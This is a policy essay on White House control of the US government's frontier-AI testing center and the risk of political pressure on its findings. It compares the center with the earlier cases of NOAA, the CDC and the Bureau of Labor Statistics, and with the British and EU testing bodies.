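Critics of White House control of AI testing include a lawyer at the liberal Brennan Center for Justice and an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute. Its defenders include Trump officials and security specialists who want national security agencies more involved. Almost nobody on either side wants the government to stop testing frontier models.

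### Softened findings and cautious staff

Some critics fear that officials might mute or alter the Center's findings, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in a November article that appeared in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Another critic, Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages an AI programme at the Federation of American Scientists, told Burke she hopes that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" will run AI policy.

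A tester can soften a finding without lying. Suppose a tester writes that a model can take over a hospital's network without human help. The report goes first to a White House official whose job includes keeping American AI companies ahead of China's. He asks whether the evidence is really that strong, and the tester, who has some doubts, agrees to milder wording. The Pentagon then reads that the model "may assist skilled attackers", even though every score in the appendix is still correct.

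Defenders can answer that officials near the president have as much reason to strengthen a warning as to weaken it, because they would share the blame for a disaster. Sean Cairncross's office, for example, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If several agencies see the raw results, one official will also find it hard to distort the findings unnoticed.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes that the Center's work "is now being censored". If the press reports are right, that fairly describes the halt to publication, but there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

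Staff might also censor themselves. A tester who has seen a director lose the job in four days could drop an awkward test without being asked. This would be very hard to detect, because there would be no written or spoken instruction that could leak. The closest evidence is that Burke's two sources asked for anonymity to protect current staff. They evidently thought retaliation was possible, but people can be afraid of talking to reporters and still write honest reports.

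The testers have an unusual protection in that they could earn much more elsewhere. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, puts the median software engineer's pay at AI companies above $500,000. The salary cap for most federal technical staff was $195,200 in 2025. Someone who refuses to soften a report can therefore afford to resign, though the colleagues who stay may be more willing to compromise.

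### Tests that reward or punish

Cato analyst Juan Londoño called Trump's June executive order on AI security a step in the right direction. But he warned in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that its vague criteria give the executive branch "a great deal of discretion", which it might use against companies.

Because the NSA's benchmarks are secret, an official who disliked a company could press for a full 30-day review of its model while a competitor's model got through in five days. Outsiders could not compare the two reviews. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, sees a similar danger in the list of roughly 100 organisations with early access to powerful models, because the government has published no criteria for joining it.

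Defenders of White House direction reply that someone has to decide which models deserve testers' limited time, and that a public benchmark would help the wrong people. Hickok herself accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. De Mooy answers that export controls solved this problem long ago. The government published the encryption key length or computing performance at which the rules applied, and kept its assessment methods secret.

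The June order against Anthropic shows that this administration will act harshly against a company it distrusts. But the Center's tests apparently had little to do with the order, and officials don't need to rig a test to punish a company. A lenient test for a friendly company is a more realistic worry, because it would be easy to arrange and nobody outside would have a reason to complain.

### Will developers keep lending their models?

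Developers lend unreleased models to the Center partly because its staff help them find flaws. If the results go straight to officials who might delay a launch, a company has a reason to lend the model later, for less time or with its filters on. Analysts quoted by the Hindustan Times in June thought companies might change their release plans if they feared security officials would slow them down. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

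Several specialists doubt that American developers will withdraw. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later" (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* notes that most major developers already had agreements with the Center, and that the order might not change in practice how they deal with the government. RUSI adds that companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, since it may help them win security contracts.

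No developer is yet known to have ended its agreement with the Center. But a company could stay in the programme and provide less access, and one that cooperates out of fear will probably do the minimum. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's colleague, argues that the government cannot assess what it cannot see, and that the order's success depends on both sides treating access as real collaboration.

The administration is encouraging the largest companies to set up internal evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. "Like, what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked Burke. Private evaluators could be a useful addition, but the companies can limit their access or dismiss them. If officials come to treat these audits as a substitute for government testing, the Center could become irrelevant even without interference.

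### Neglected harms and wary allies

Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center, objects to the choice of an intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, and a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Toh thinks these appointments present model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and make consumer protection, privacy and civil rights secondary. Officials who spend their careers on espionage and hacking will naturally ask for tests of those threats. Once the results are secret, people with other concerns can't see what the testers have missed.

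Hickok makes the same criticism of the June order. The order gives security agencies early access to systems that companies trained on huge amounts of personal data, but it does not address privacy or civil liberties. She also found that it does not require unclassified summaries to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The administration's supporters reply that other agencies already handle ordinary harms. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, defends using existing laws against "concrete harms" instead of building a new bureaucracy around hypothetical ones. It points out that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies over alleged rogue-AI incidents. The commission's chairman also helps lead the Force, so consumer protection has at least one representative there.

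The documents support Toh and Hickok's claims about what the government has left out. But the Center's own tests concentrated on weapons and hacking under Biden too, so the security agencies did not remove fairness from them. A body with a few dozen staff can't test for everything. Toh and Hickok object mainly to priorities and secrecy, and their objection would hold even if every published result were accurate.

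More speculatively, Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's power to evaluate models, which Parliament and member states set out in a published law. An ally that can't see how the Americans reached a result might ignore it or repeat the test.

Close allies already exchange intelligence with the NSA, though, and could see secret results that the public can't. As examples of lost confidence, RUSI cites a British industry coalition's plan to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model and the European Commission's desire for more home-grown AI. Both respond to a fear of losing access to American models, which grew after the June shutdown, and neither is evidence that anyone distrusts American test results. UK AISI was still willing to publish a joint assessment with the Center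 in July.

### The case for presidential direction

The simplest argument for moving the testers closer to the president is that he might pay more attention to them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours a larger Center, describes AI briefings for policymakers as infrequent, high-level and sanitised. It also reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

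The order against Anthropic strengthens this argument. If the Center's director had been in the room when cabinet officials decided what to do about Fable, he could have proposed running the prompts from Amazon's jailbreak on other companies' models before Lutnick signed the order. A tester with an office near Cairncross's might have run that test in an afternoon.

The evidence that closeness to the White House brings money is weaker. According to the Institute for Progress, the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for the Center, well above its current funding but far below the $84 million that the institute thinks it needs. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, so the Center's reported move toward the White House probably doesn't explain it. The administration could also fund the Center without waiting for Congress.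 NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and the institute estimates that the agency's leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. A large transfer to the Center would be good evidence for the defenders' view.

Defenders also argue that the president should answer for national security. The Constitution gives the president executive power, and voters can blame the president if a foreign power uses an American model to shut down a port, but they can't vote out a laboratory director. Siegel Singh's wording is open to this objection because she told Burke that she wanted experts "to enact policy", which goes further than measuring models and reporting the results.

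A president must also weigh risks that a test of one model doesn't measure. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Townhall, that "not being first" in AI would increase the dangers from America's adversaries. If he is right, a delay that makes one model safer could leave the country less safe. A technician can estimate how well a model hacks, but has no special authority to decide how much of America's lead to give up for a safer launch.

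Nguyen thinks technicians and security officials need each other. In his view, AI companies see existential risk "in every corner" and lack the security experience to judge which risks they can act on. Security officials also see risk everywhere, but they lack the technical knowledge to pick out the new threats. This is a good reason for the two groups to work together, whether or not the technicians keep their own director and publish their own reports.

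Ferren gives the best explanation of why some secrecy helps. He describes the June order as an attempt to give defenders a head start by giving them a powerful model early, so they can find and fix security flaws in their software before attackers have anything as good. A detailed public report would shorten that head start, though this reason for secrecy applies only while the head start lasts. Ferren doubts the plan will work well, because school districts and water plants are slow to install fixes and other models may soon match the first one.

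In the report relayed by CNA, a White House official gave poor coordination as the reason for moving the Center's leaders. Poor coordination is a real problem too, but the White House is responsible for some of it. According to the Hindustan Times, some administration officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the June order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. The administration had scattered the work further two months before the order's deadline for a plan.

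Finally, defenders deny that there was ever a neutral Center for Trump to politicise. The America First Policy Institute accuses the Biden administration of trying to impose diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) on it. The institute cites a 2024 presidential memorandum in which Biden tried to give the Center voluntary testing for "discrimination and bias". It also cites a 2023 framework on AI risk, but that came from the Center's parent agency, NIST, rather than the Center. The institute concedes that the Center "has not worked on DEI initiatives". Its evidence therefore shows that the Biden administration tried to set the Center's priorities, much as Trump has, but not that any results were corrupted.

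The institute wants Congress to authorise the Center for "national security and objective metrology" (the science of measurement), raise its budget to between $50 million and $100 million a year, and forbid DEI work so that future administrations can't "co-opt" it. This is an argument for protecting the Center from presidents, or at least from Democratic ones, and anyone who makes it will find it hard to argue that the Center should do whatever the current president wants.

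### Can a finding be kept apart from a decision?

Both sides praise independent measurement, but they disagree about how much of a test is measurement. Chris Fall, who ran the Center under Trump, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

The result of an AI evaluation depends heavily on how hard the testers try. The Institute for Progress explains that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most it can do. Nguyen adds that a model can look unremarkable on its own and become a potent hacking tool inside an automated system. A manager who cuts the testing from two weeks to two days may therefore get a lower score without altering any data. Defenders can reasonably say that deciding how much effort to put into testing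 is a policy choice, so every score depends partly on policy.

But in some parts of the work, fact and judgment can be clearly separated. Once the testers have fixed the task, the time and the number of attempts, a result such as eight successes in ten attempts is a fact. Whether that rate is too dangerous is for someone with authority to decide. Words such as "serious" mix fact and judgment, so a report that uses them should also give the count.

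Defenders of White House direction need test findings kept separate from the president's decision as much as critics do. Their best argument is that the president takes responsibility for the decision. He can't do that properly if a subordinate has adjusted the findings to suit what the president seemed to want, even if he plans to overrule the testers.

### Is influence worth some independence?

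Most critics don't object to closeness to the president in itself. The Federation of American Scientists, where Siegel Singh works, published a memo proposing a much larger Center that would give emergency assessments directly to the president and the National Security Council. In Transformer's view, UK AISI has more influence across its government than the Center has in Washington, although it also lacks direct regulatory powers. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

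Suppose the Center tests 100 models and correctly identifies the ten that are dangerous. If it is independent but remote from the White House, it issues ten warnings and officials act on three. If it is inside the White House, officials soften four of the warnings but act on five of the other six, stopping two more dangerous releases.

The close Center also produces 94 clean reports, four of them wrong. A hospital choosing a model can't tell which four are wrong, and those four are probably about models from the companies with the best political connections. With the remote Center, all 90 clean reports are reliable. So whether closeness is worth it depends on how often officials ignore an independent warning and how often they would soften one from their own staff. The Fable case suggests that officials paid little attention to the Center when it was remote. Nobody outside the government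 knows how often they would soften its warnings.

The trade-off is also less strict than the example implies, because testers could brief the president and publish a summary a month later. Defenders who want the Center to have influence would lose very little by allowing this, unless they also want to control what the public learns.

### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose a company on excellent terms with the president plans to release a model next Monday. Today the Center's testers find that, with its filters off, the model can take over a simulated company network in eight attempts out of ten, compared with three for the best earlier model. The testers also found a way around the filters in two days.

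Both sides would want the testers to start by telling the developer at once, keeping the method secret, and warning the people who defend important networks.

A defender of White House direction would expect a faster response if the testers worked for Cairncross. Cairncross would hear the result that afternoon and ask the NSA to repeat the test. The Treasury would use its new clearinghouse to warn software companies about the flaws the model exploited. By Thursday, Cairncross would have persuaded the developer to begin with a few trusted customers while it repaired the filters. A report sent up through NIST and the Commerce Department might have reached him after the launch.

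A critic would expect the developer's chief executive to phone the president on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an official would ask the testers whether a simulated network is realistic. The question is fair but can't be answered quickly, so the report would be labeled "preliminary" and the launch would go ahead. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that Trump's transactional style invites appeals like the executive's, and notes that some developers have made large donations to him or his projects. It also cites reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House job, helped persuade Trump to hold off on the May draft of the order.

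The law would allow that outcome. The review is voluntary, and the Brennan Center points out that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, though it might fear retaliation. The NSA's director could designate the model as a covered one, but according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, he would consult Cairncross, Michael Kratsios and others. Cairncross and Kratsios have reportedly been co-managing the Center, so they would have a say in both the designation and its consequences.

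Critics disagree about how much power the government should have to delay a model's release. The Brennan Center wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt one. De Mooy would allow a model's release when the review period ends unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. Under her rule, a company the president favoured might well launch on time, but so would a company the president disliked.

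The president could also have a respectable reason to allow the launch. He might think that American hospitals and banks need the model to find flaws in their own systems, and that a Chinese model will be as good by spring. A defender would say that this is his decision and that voters can punish him if it goes wrong. But if hackers use the model to shut down a hospital in March, voters will blame him for ignoring the testers only if they learn that the testers warned him, and the June order doesn't require anyone to tell them. If only Wednesday's "preliminary" report survives, even an investigator with a subpoena might conclude that the testers had been unsure.

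## What do other agencies and other countries show about political pressure on technical findings?

Other American agencies have published technical findings for far longer than the Center, and several have faced a White House that disliked the results. In the three best-documented cases, which involved a hurricane, a pandemic and the job market, investigators and reporters found little or no tampering with data. Officials instead put pressure on the wording or timing of the findings, or on the people responsible for them.

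### The hurricane statement

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the National Weather Service, is part of the Commerce Department, as is the Center. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the coast, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. About twenty minutes later, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that Dorian would not affect the state. Trump then showed reporters a map on which someone had apparently added Alabama with a marker pen.

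On 5 September Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to ask for a correction, an explanation or both. The next morning NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, met Commerce officials at the department's headquarters. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020), the group started by working out what NOAA had told the president and when, then wrote a public statement. Most of them could not or would not tell investigators whose idea it was to write one. NOAA issued it unsigned that day. The statement criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the forecast probabilities.

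A Commerce official, David Dewhirst, typed the drafts on his iPad and kept none of the earlier versions. Jacobs remembered one that was "just ripping" the Birmingham office. He and other NOAA staff said they had objected to naming the office and that the department had overruled them. Ross and four of his officials did not recall any objection. The investigators could not settle the disagreement without the drafts, and anyone investigating a softened AI evaluation could face the same problem.

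The statement was accurate in a narrow sense. Forecast maps gave a small part of Alabama a 5% to 10% chance of tropical-storm-force winds, so "any" was too strong. Jacobs called this "splitting hairs". Nobody altered a forecast, but the department used a technicality to make a sound public warning look like a mistake. The inspector general, Peggy Gustafson, warned that this could make forecasters more hesitant in future emergencies.

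The statement was public, and many NOAA staff were furious about it. Gustafson opened her inquiry the next day. Her first memo, *Request for Information Pursuant to the Inspector General Act of 1978* (Gustafson, 2019), described the Birmingham tweet as apparently a response to the president. After interviewing the forecasters, she found no evidence that they had known about his tweet. They had been answering questions from worried residents.

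Publishing the inquiry's results caused another dispute. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reports that Gustafson accused the department of delaying and thwarting the release of her full report, and that the department denied this. WSLS's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump hurricane flap* (2020) reports that senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, wrote jointly to Ross that they expected his staff to cooperate.

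A separate study commissioned by NOAA concluded that Jacobs and another NOAA official had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Commerce IG Slams Department Officials for Sharpiegate, Congress Wants Answers*. Trump nonetheless made Jacobs NOAA's permanent head in 2025.

### The CDC's weekly reports

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes new findings about disease in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. Before the pandemic, officials outside the CDC did not see its articles in advance. That changed in May 2020, after the journal published an article on the government's early response to the coronavirus. Health Secretary Alex Azar and others were unhappy that the article did not conclude that the government had done everything it could.

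Two of the CDC's senior political appointees said Azar threatened to take control of the journal if the agency would not "get in line". The CDC then began sending summaries of forthcoming articles to Michael Caputo, a Trump ally who ran the health department's public affairs office, and to his adviser Paul Alexander.

The House's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which Democrats controlled, interviewed 19 senior officials and reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents. It found that political appointees had tried to alter, rebut or delay at least 19 CDC scientific reports, and had succeeded in altering or delaying at least five. A warning about a dangerous syndrome in children went out a day late. An article on prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, a drug Trump had promoted, appeared more than two months late.

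Republicans dispute the claim of interference. In the House Oversight Committee's *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications*, they say that the journal's editor-in-chief, Charlotte Kent, confirmed that its scientific integrity was never compromised. PBS's *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread* reports that the health department had also denied any political interference.

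CDC officials told the subcommittee that the journal's integrity had survived, but a sound article can still be published too late. Figures on children hospitalized with the virus were due on 7 August 2020, but the CDC published them a week later, when many parents were deciding whether to send their children back to school.

The arrangement ended because a Politico reporter asked the health department about Alexander on 9 September. Two days later, the CDC's acting chief of staff told Kent to take Alexander off the mailing list, and Alexander left the department within a week. Another editor, Christine Casey, said her superior had told her to delete an email in which Alexander threatened to stop the journal, and that she understood the order came from the CDC's director, Robert Redfield. She printed a copy before deleting it. Redfield and her superior both denied giving the instruction.

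The White House limited the CDC's press briefings by leaving requests for approval unanswered. On 25 February 2020, Nancy Messonnier, a CDC scientist, warned reporters that the coronavirus would spread in the United States. This angered Trump, and the next day the vice president's office took over approval of the agency's media contacts. The CDC did not hold another telephone briefing until mid-June. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, said nobody had told him that approvals had ended, but for a while none came. An official could keep the Center quiet in the same way, without issuing an order that Congress could request.

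Stephen Miller, who succeeded Susie Wiles as Trump's chief of staff in November 2026, appears briefly in the subcommittee's report. He was a White House senior adviser during the pandemic. In March 2020 the CDC used its public health powers to order the southern border closed to most migrants. Martin Cetron, who ran the division responsible, said his team had not drafted the order, which was "handed to us". Cetron remembered Miller speaking on calls about it, and excused himself from the work. The order was a policy decision rather than a scientific finding, but it relied on the CDC's reputation for expertise.

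### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours and claimed she had "faked" the figures, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. McEntarfer first heard of her firing from a reporter and was officially notified in a short email, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former BLS Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired Over Jobs Data* (2025).

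The accusation doesn't fit how the bureau works. It regularly revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey. The commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer to a four-year term, and she was in its second year.

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. He then picked Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. At his Senate hearing, Matsumoto said that he had seen no fabricated data at the bureau and that large revisions had technical explanations, according to the Greek news site Dnews. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 in August 2026.

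The bureau continued to publish bad news. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that, a few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, the bureau released its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. She adds that there has been no evidence of manipulation. The dismissal therefore seems to have had no effect on the numbers.

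Political pressure probably affected how people saw federal statistics. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* cites surveys in which the share of Americans who thought federal statistics were generally accurate fell from 40% to 32% between June and September 2025. A broader measure of trust fell from 57% in June 2025 to 50% in February 2026, and the American Statistical Association put it at 51% in September 2026. Among people who had used federal statistics, trust stayed at about 80%.

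*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that preserving that trust is worth about $25 for every dollar of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget. The estimate is based on how much uncertainty about economic policy rose after the firing and what such a rise costs the economy. The paper acknowledges that the figure is rough. The effect of the firing is hard to isolate because the bad jobs report came out the same day and Trump had announced new tariffs the night before.

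Lack of money and staff may have harmed the statistics more than the dismissal did. According to Mutikani, more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations. In 2025 the bureau collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Governments of both parties had underfunded it for years. In *BLS Challenges in Collecting and Reporting Economic Data*, Nicolosi announced that the Labor Department's inspector general was beginning a review of these difficulties and of the job revisions. An official can reduce the amount of unwelcome information an agency produces by cutting its budget, and the cut will look like an effort to save money.

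### Do political appointees make agencies worse?

Scandals are a poor sample of how political control usually works. David Lewis, a political scientist then at Princeton, studied ordinary programmes instead. President George W. Bush's budget office had scored hundreds of them with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Budget examiners and agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme. A clear purpose counted for 20% of the score, planning for 10%, management for 20% and results for 50%. Programmes graded in the 2006 budget averaged about 63 out of 100.

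*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) found that programmes scored systematically lower when a political appointee ran the bureau responsible than when a career civil servant did. Lewis's sample included 245 bureau chiefs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies run by career execs get better management grades* (2005). The appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with better scores. Career managers had more experience in the bureau and more time in the job, both of which were associated with better scores.

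A later study of 1,016 programmes by Nick Gallo and Lewis separated appointees by background. Appointees from the president's campaign or party did worse than both other appointees and career managers, according to the abstract in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). Gallo and Lewis concede that such appointments arguably make agencies more accountable.

The scores came from a Republican White House, and *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* notes that liberal agencies and programmes tended to do worse. Lewis anticipated the objection that the grading was biased. Such bias would distort his comparison only if the programmes the graders disliked were also more likely to be run by appointees, and a statistical model can adjust for that if it includes the source of the bias. A more basic limitation here is that the scores measure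 how well someone runs a programme, and an excellent manager could still suppress a report.

There is also evidence that some political control helps. A 2006 study by Lewis, George Krause and James Douglas, which Lewis summarises, compared forecasting agencies in American states. The most accurate forecasts came from agencies where either a political appointee led career employees with job protection, or a career director led employees whom the government could dismiss at will. One explanation is that appointees and career staff correct each other's biases. Appointees may notice when specialists have stopped questioning their own methods, and specialists with secure jobs can tell an appointee that a forecast is too optimistic.

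Research on federal forecasters found no difference in the accuracy of current-year forecasts between types of agency. The White House budget office was more optimistic than the Social Security Administration in some of its longer-range forecasts, but its optimism did not vary with the degree of politicisation.

The Center in 2025 resembled neither of the successful mixtures. The Secretary chose its director, and nearly all of its staff were on probation, so neither had much job security. Its leadership has also lacked the long tenure that went with good scores in Lewis's study, since Chris Fall led it for only three months. These studies don't show that its evaluations are worse as a result, because forecasting tax revenue is very different from trying to break an AI model's safeguards, and nobody has scored the Center in the same way.

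### What does not carry over to a small office

The BLS publishes a timetable for its releases, so banks would notice within minutes if the monthly jobs report didn't appear. The Center has no published timetable for its evaluations, so nobody outside it can tell when one is late.

Outsiders can also check the older agencies' work. Anyone could see whether the hurricane reached Alabama, and private economists can compare the government's job figures with payroll records. But very few people can test a frontier model before its release, and most of them work for the developer or under a contract with it.

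McEntarfer lost her job despite her fixed term and Senate confirmation, but those protections made her removal a public event. Because her successor needed the Senate's approval, Republicans who disliked Antoni had a chance to object. The Center's director has neither a fixed term nor a Senate vote, so the Commerce Department can quietly replace a director with someone no senator has questioned.

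An agency's size affects how much risk its staff take when they complain. The CDC has thousands of employees, and some of those who testified had worked in government for decades. The Center has a few dozen staff, so officials could probably guess who had talked to a reporter. Departures can also do more harm at a small agency, because it may have only one person who understands a particular test. A large agency can lose a few experienced people and still produce its reports.

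One protection also applies to the Center. Gustafson, who investigated NOAA's statement, was inspector general of the Commerce Department, which includes the Center, so a successor could ask who told the Center to stop publishing in June 2026. But Gustafson noted that she had no jurisdiction to examine how White House staff briefed the president on the hurricane. If the Center's managers now report to a White House office, a Commerce inspector general could collect the emails the Center received but might not learn why anyone sent them.

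### The British institute

UK AISI has no more legal protection than the Center. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties. Ministers changed its name and narrowed its focus by announcement in February 2025, much as Lutnick did with the Center four months later. In the same announcement, ministers revealed a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The British government was seeking help from a company whose models it tested, a conflict of interest unrelated to party politics.

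The most obvious difference between the Center and UK AISI is money, though accounts of the gap vary. Garance Burke's Associated Press article, published in La Nación, puts the Center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the Center's funding, but it includes the Center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which brings the Center's total to about $15 million. That implies a British budget of a little under $90 million.

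The two ratios differ mainly because they use different American figures. The remaining gap of up to $10 million could come from rounding, exchange rates or the choice of year. Britain spends about five to nine times as much, depending on the figures used. UK AISI has only a little over three times as many staff, so it can probably also spend more per person on salaries, computing or outside research.

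British testers depend on developers' goodwill as much as American ones do. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos 5.1 out of the British testers' pre-release tests. But UK AISI's findings reach the public more often than those of American testers. Some appear in joint reports, like the one on Kimi K3, and others in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Developers write these documents and may decide how much of a finding to include, but a minister who wanted to keep a finding out of them would need the developer's help.

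UK AISI also has closer ties to those in power than the Center had for most of its history. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend their networks. These links probably help explain why Transformer considers UK AISI more influential than the Center.

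Leung's two jobs could allow the political pressure that critics fear in Washington. A prime minister who wants investment from AI companies could let her know that a harsh report would be unwelcome, and she would then return to the body that writes it. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The reported American arrangement carries a greater risk because Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who would manage the testers, are White House officials, whereas Leung is a senior tester who also advises the head of government. She can explain a result to him without a political aide summarising it first.

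British ministers also have less reason to distort the results. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and most of the other models that UK AISI tests come from the United States or China. A bad result is therefore less likely to embarrass a national champion. But no official inquiry has examined UK AISI's internal dealings as Gustafson examined NOAA's, so the lack of a known scandal is mildly reassuring at best.

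### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has given its AI Office legal powers that the American and British testers lack. Under the AI Act, a 2024 law, the Office can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine these developers took effect only in August 2026, so it has little track record.

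The EU AI Office has a basis in statute, but it is part of the European Commission and answers to the Commission's political leadership, which also wants the European AI industry to grow.

Companies began lobbying well before the Office could punish anyone. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how developers could meet their duties under the law, and the Commission published it in July 2025. During the drafting, developers had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that this gave them privileged access. But regulators need to know whether a rule is workable, and developers are the people to ask. Some developers were still dissatisfied. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A legal power to inspect models makes access harder to refuse, but it also gives companies more reason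 to fight over the details of the rules.

### Which features go with published and useful findings?

Findings seem most likely to come out when publication is routine. The BLS continued to release weak figures under an acting commissioner after a president fired the previous commissioner for releasing them. It did miss some figures for October and November 2025, but that was because of a 43-day government shutdown. The CDC's journal also continued to appear every week, though political appointees delayed some articles once they could see them before publication. Pressure worked best on communications that needed approval each time, such as the CDC's briefings, or that had no established procedure, such as NOAA's unsigned statement.

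Whether anyone uses the findings depends partly on the testing body's staff and its access to government. UK AISI has no statutory basis or power to compel developers, but it has enough staff to find flaws that developers want to fix, and someone who can take the results to the prime minister. A fixed term for the director would provide neither. The EU has instead chosen to compel developers, which may matter more when a finding would delay a developer by months and it no longer wants to cooperate voluntarily.

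These features come from a few bodies that differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at most. The American cases are also only those that somebody noticed, and routine oversight uncovered none of them. NOAA's statement was public from the start, a reporter asked about Alexander's emails, and Trump announced McEntarfer's dismissal himself. If an official quietly shelved one of the Center's reports, there might be no statement, email or announcement to prompt an investigation.

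## What would protect testing from partisan control?

Officials can steer the Center in five ways: through its mandate, appointments, money, publications and reporting line. Members of Congress, state legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed ways to protect testing, but none would block all five. Any bills in Congress that have not become law will lapse on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities and a Republican president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

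### Writing the Center into law

Codifying the Center and its duties in statute would prevent a president from abolishing it by executive order. The House Science Committee passed a similar bill in September 2024 with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to its *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), but the bill never became law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried again in June 2026 with H.R. 9363, which the committee approved 29 to 0, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

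The bill would mainly protect the testing mandate. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the director to evaluate frontier systems from the United States as well as from foreign adversaries. A commerce secretary who told the testers to evaluate only Chinese models would be defying Congress. But the director would decide which systems count as frontier systems, and American developers could still refuse to provide theirs for testing.

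The bill would also give the director more standing in Washington. The White House would have to include the director whenever it convened agencies on AI policy, a rule that would have given Chris Fall a good claim to join the June discussions about Anthropic. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. But these powers would not stop the White House from giving the director instructions. Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, is one of the two officials who have reportedly been co-managing the Center.

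Under the bill, the director "may" release an evaluation but does not have to. This would be a slight improvement, because a White House official who ordered a halt to publication would be overriding a choice that Congress had given to the director. But the Secretary would still appoint the director and could dismiss one who published too much. The bill also forbids releasing information from a developer without its consent. It is unclear whether this covers scores the Center produces by testing a borrowed model. If it does, companies could veto most reports on American models.

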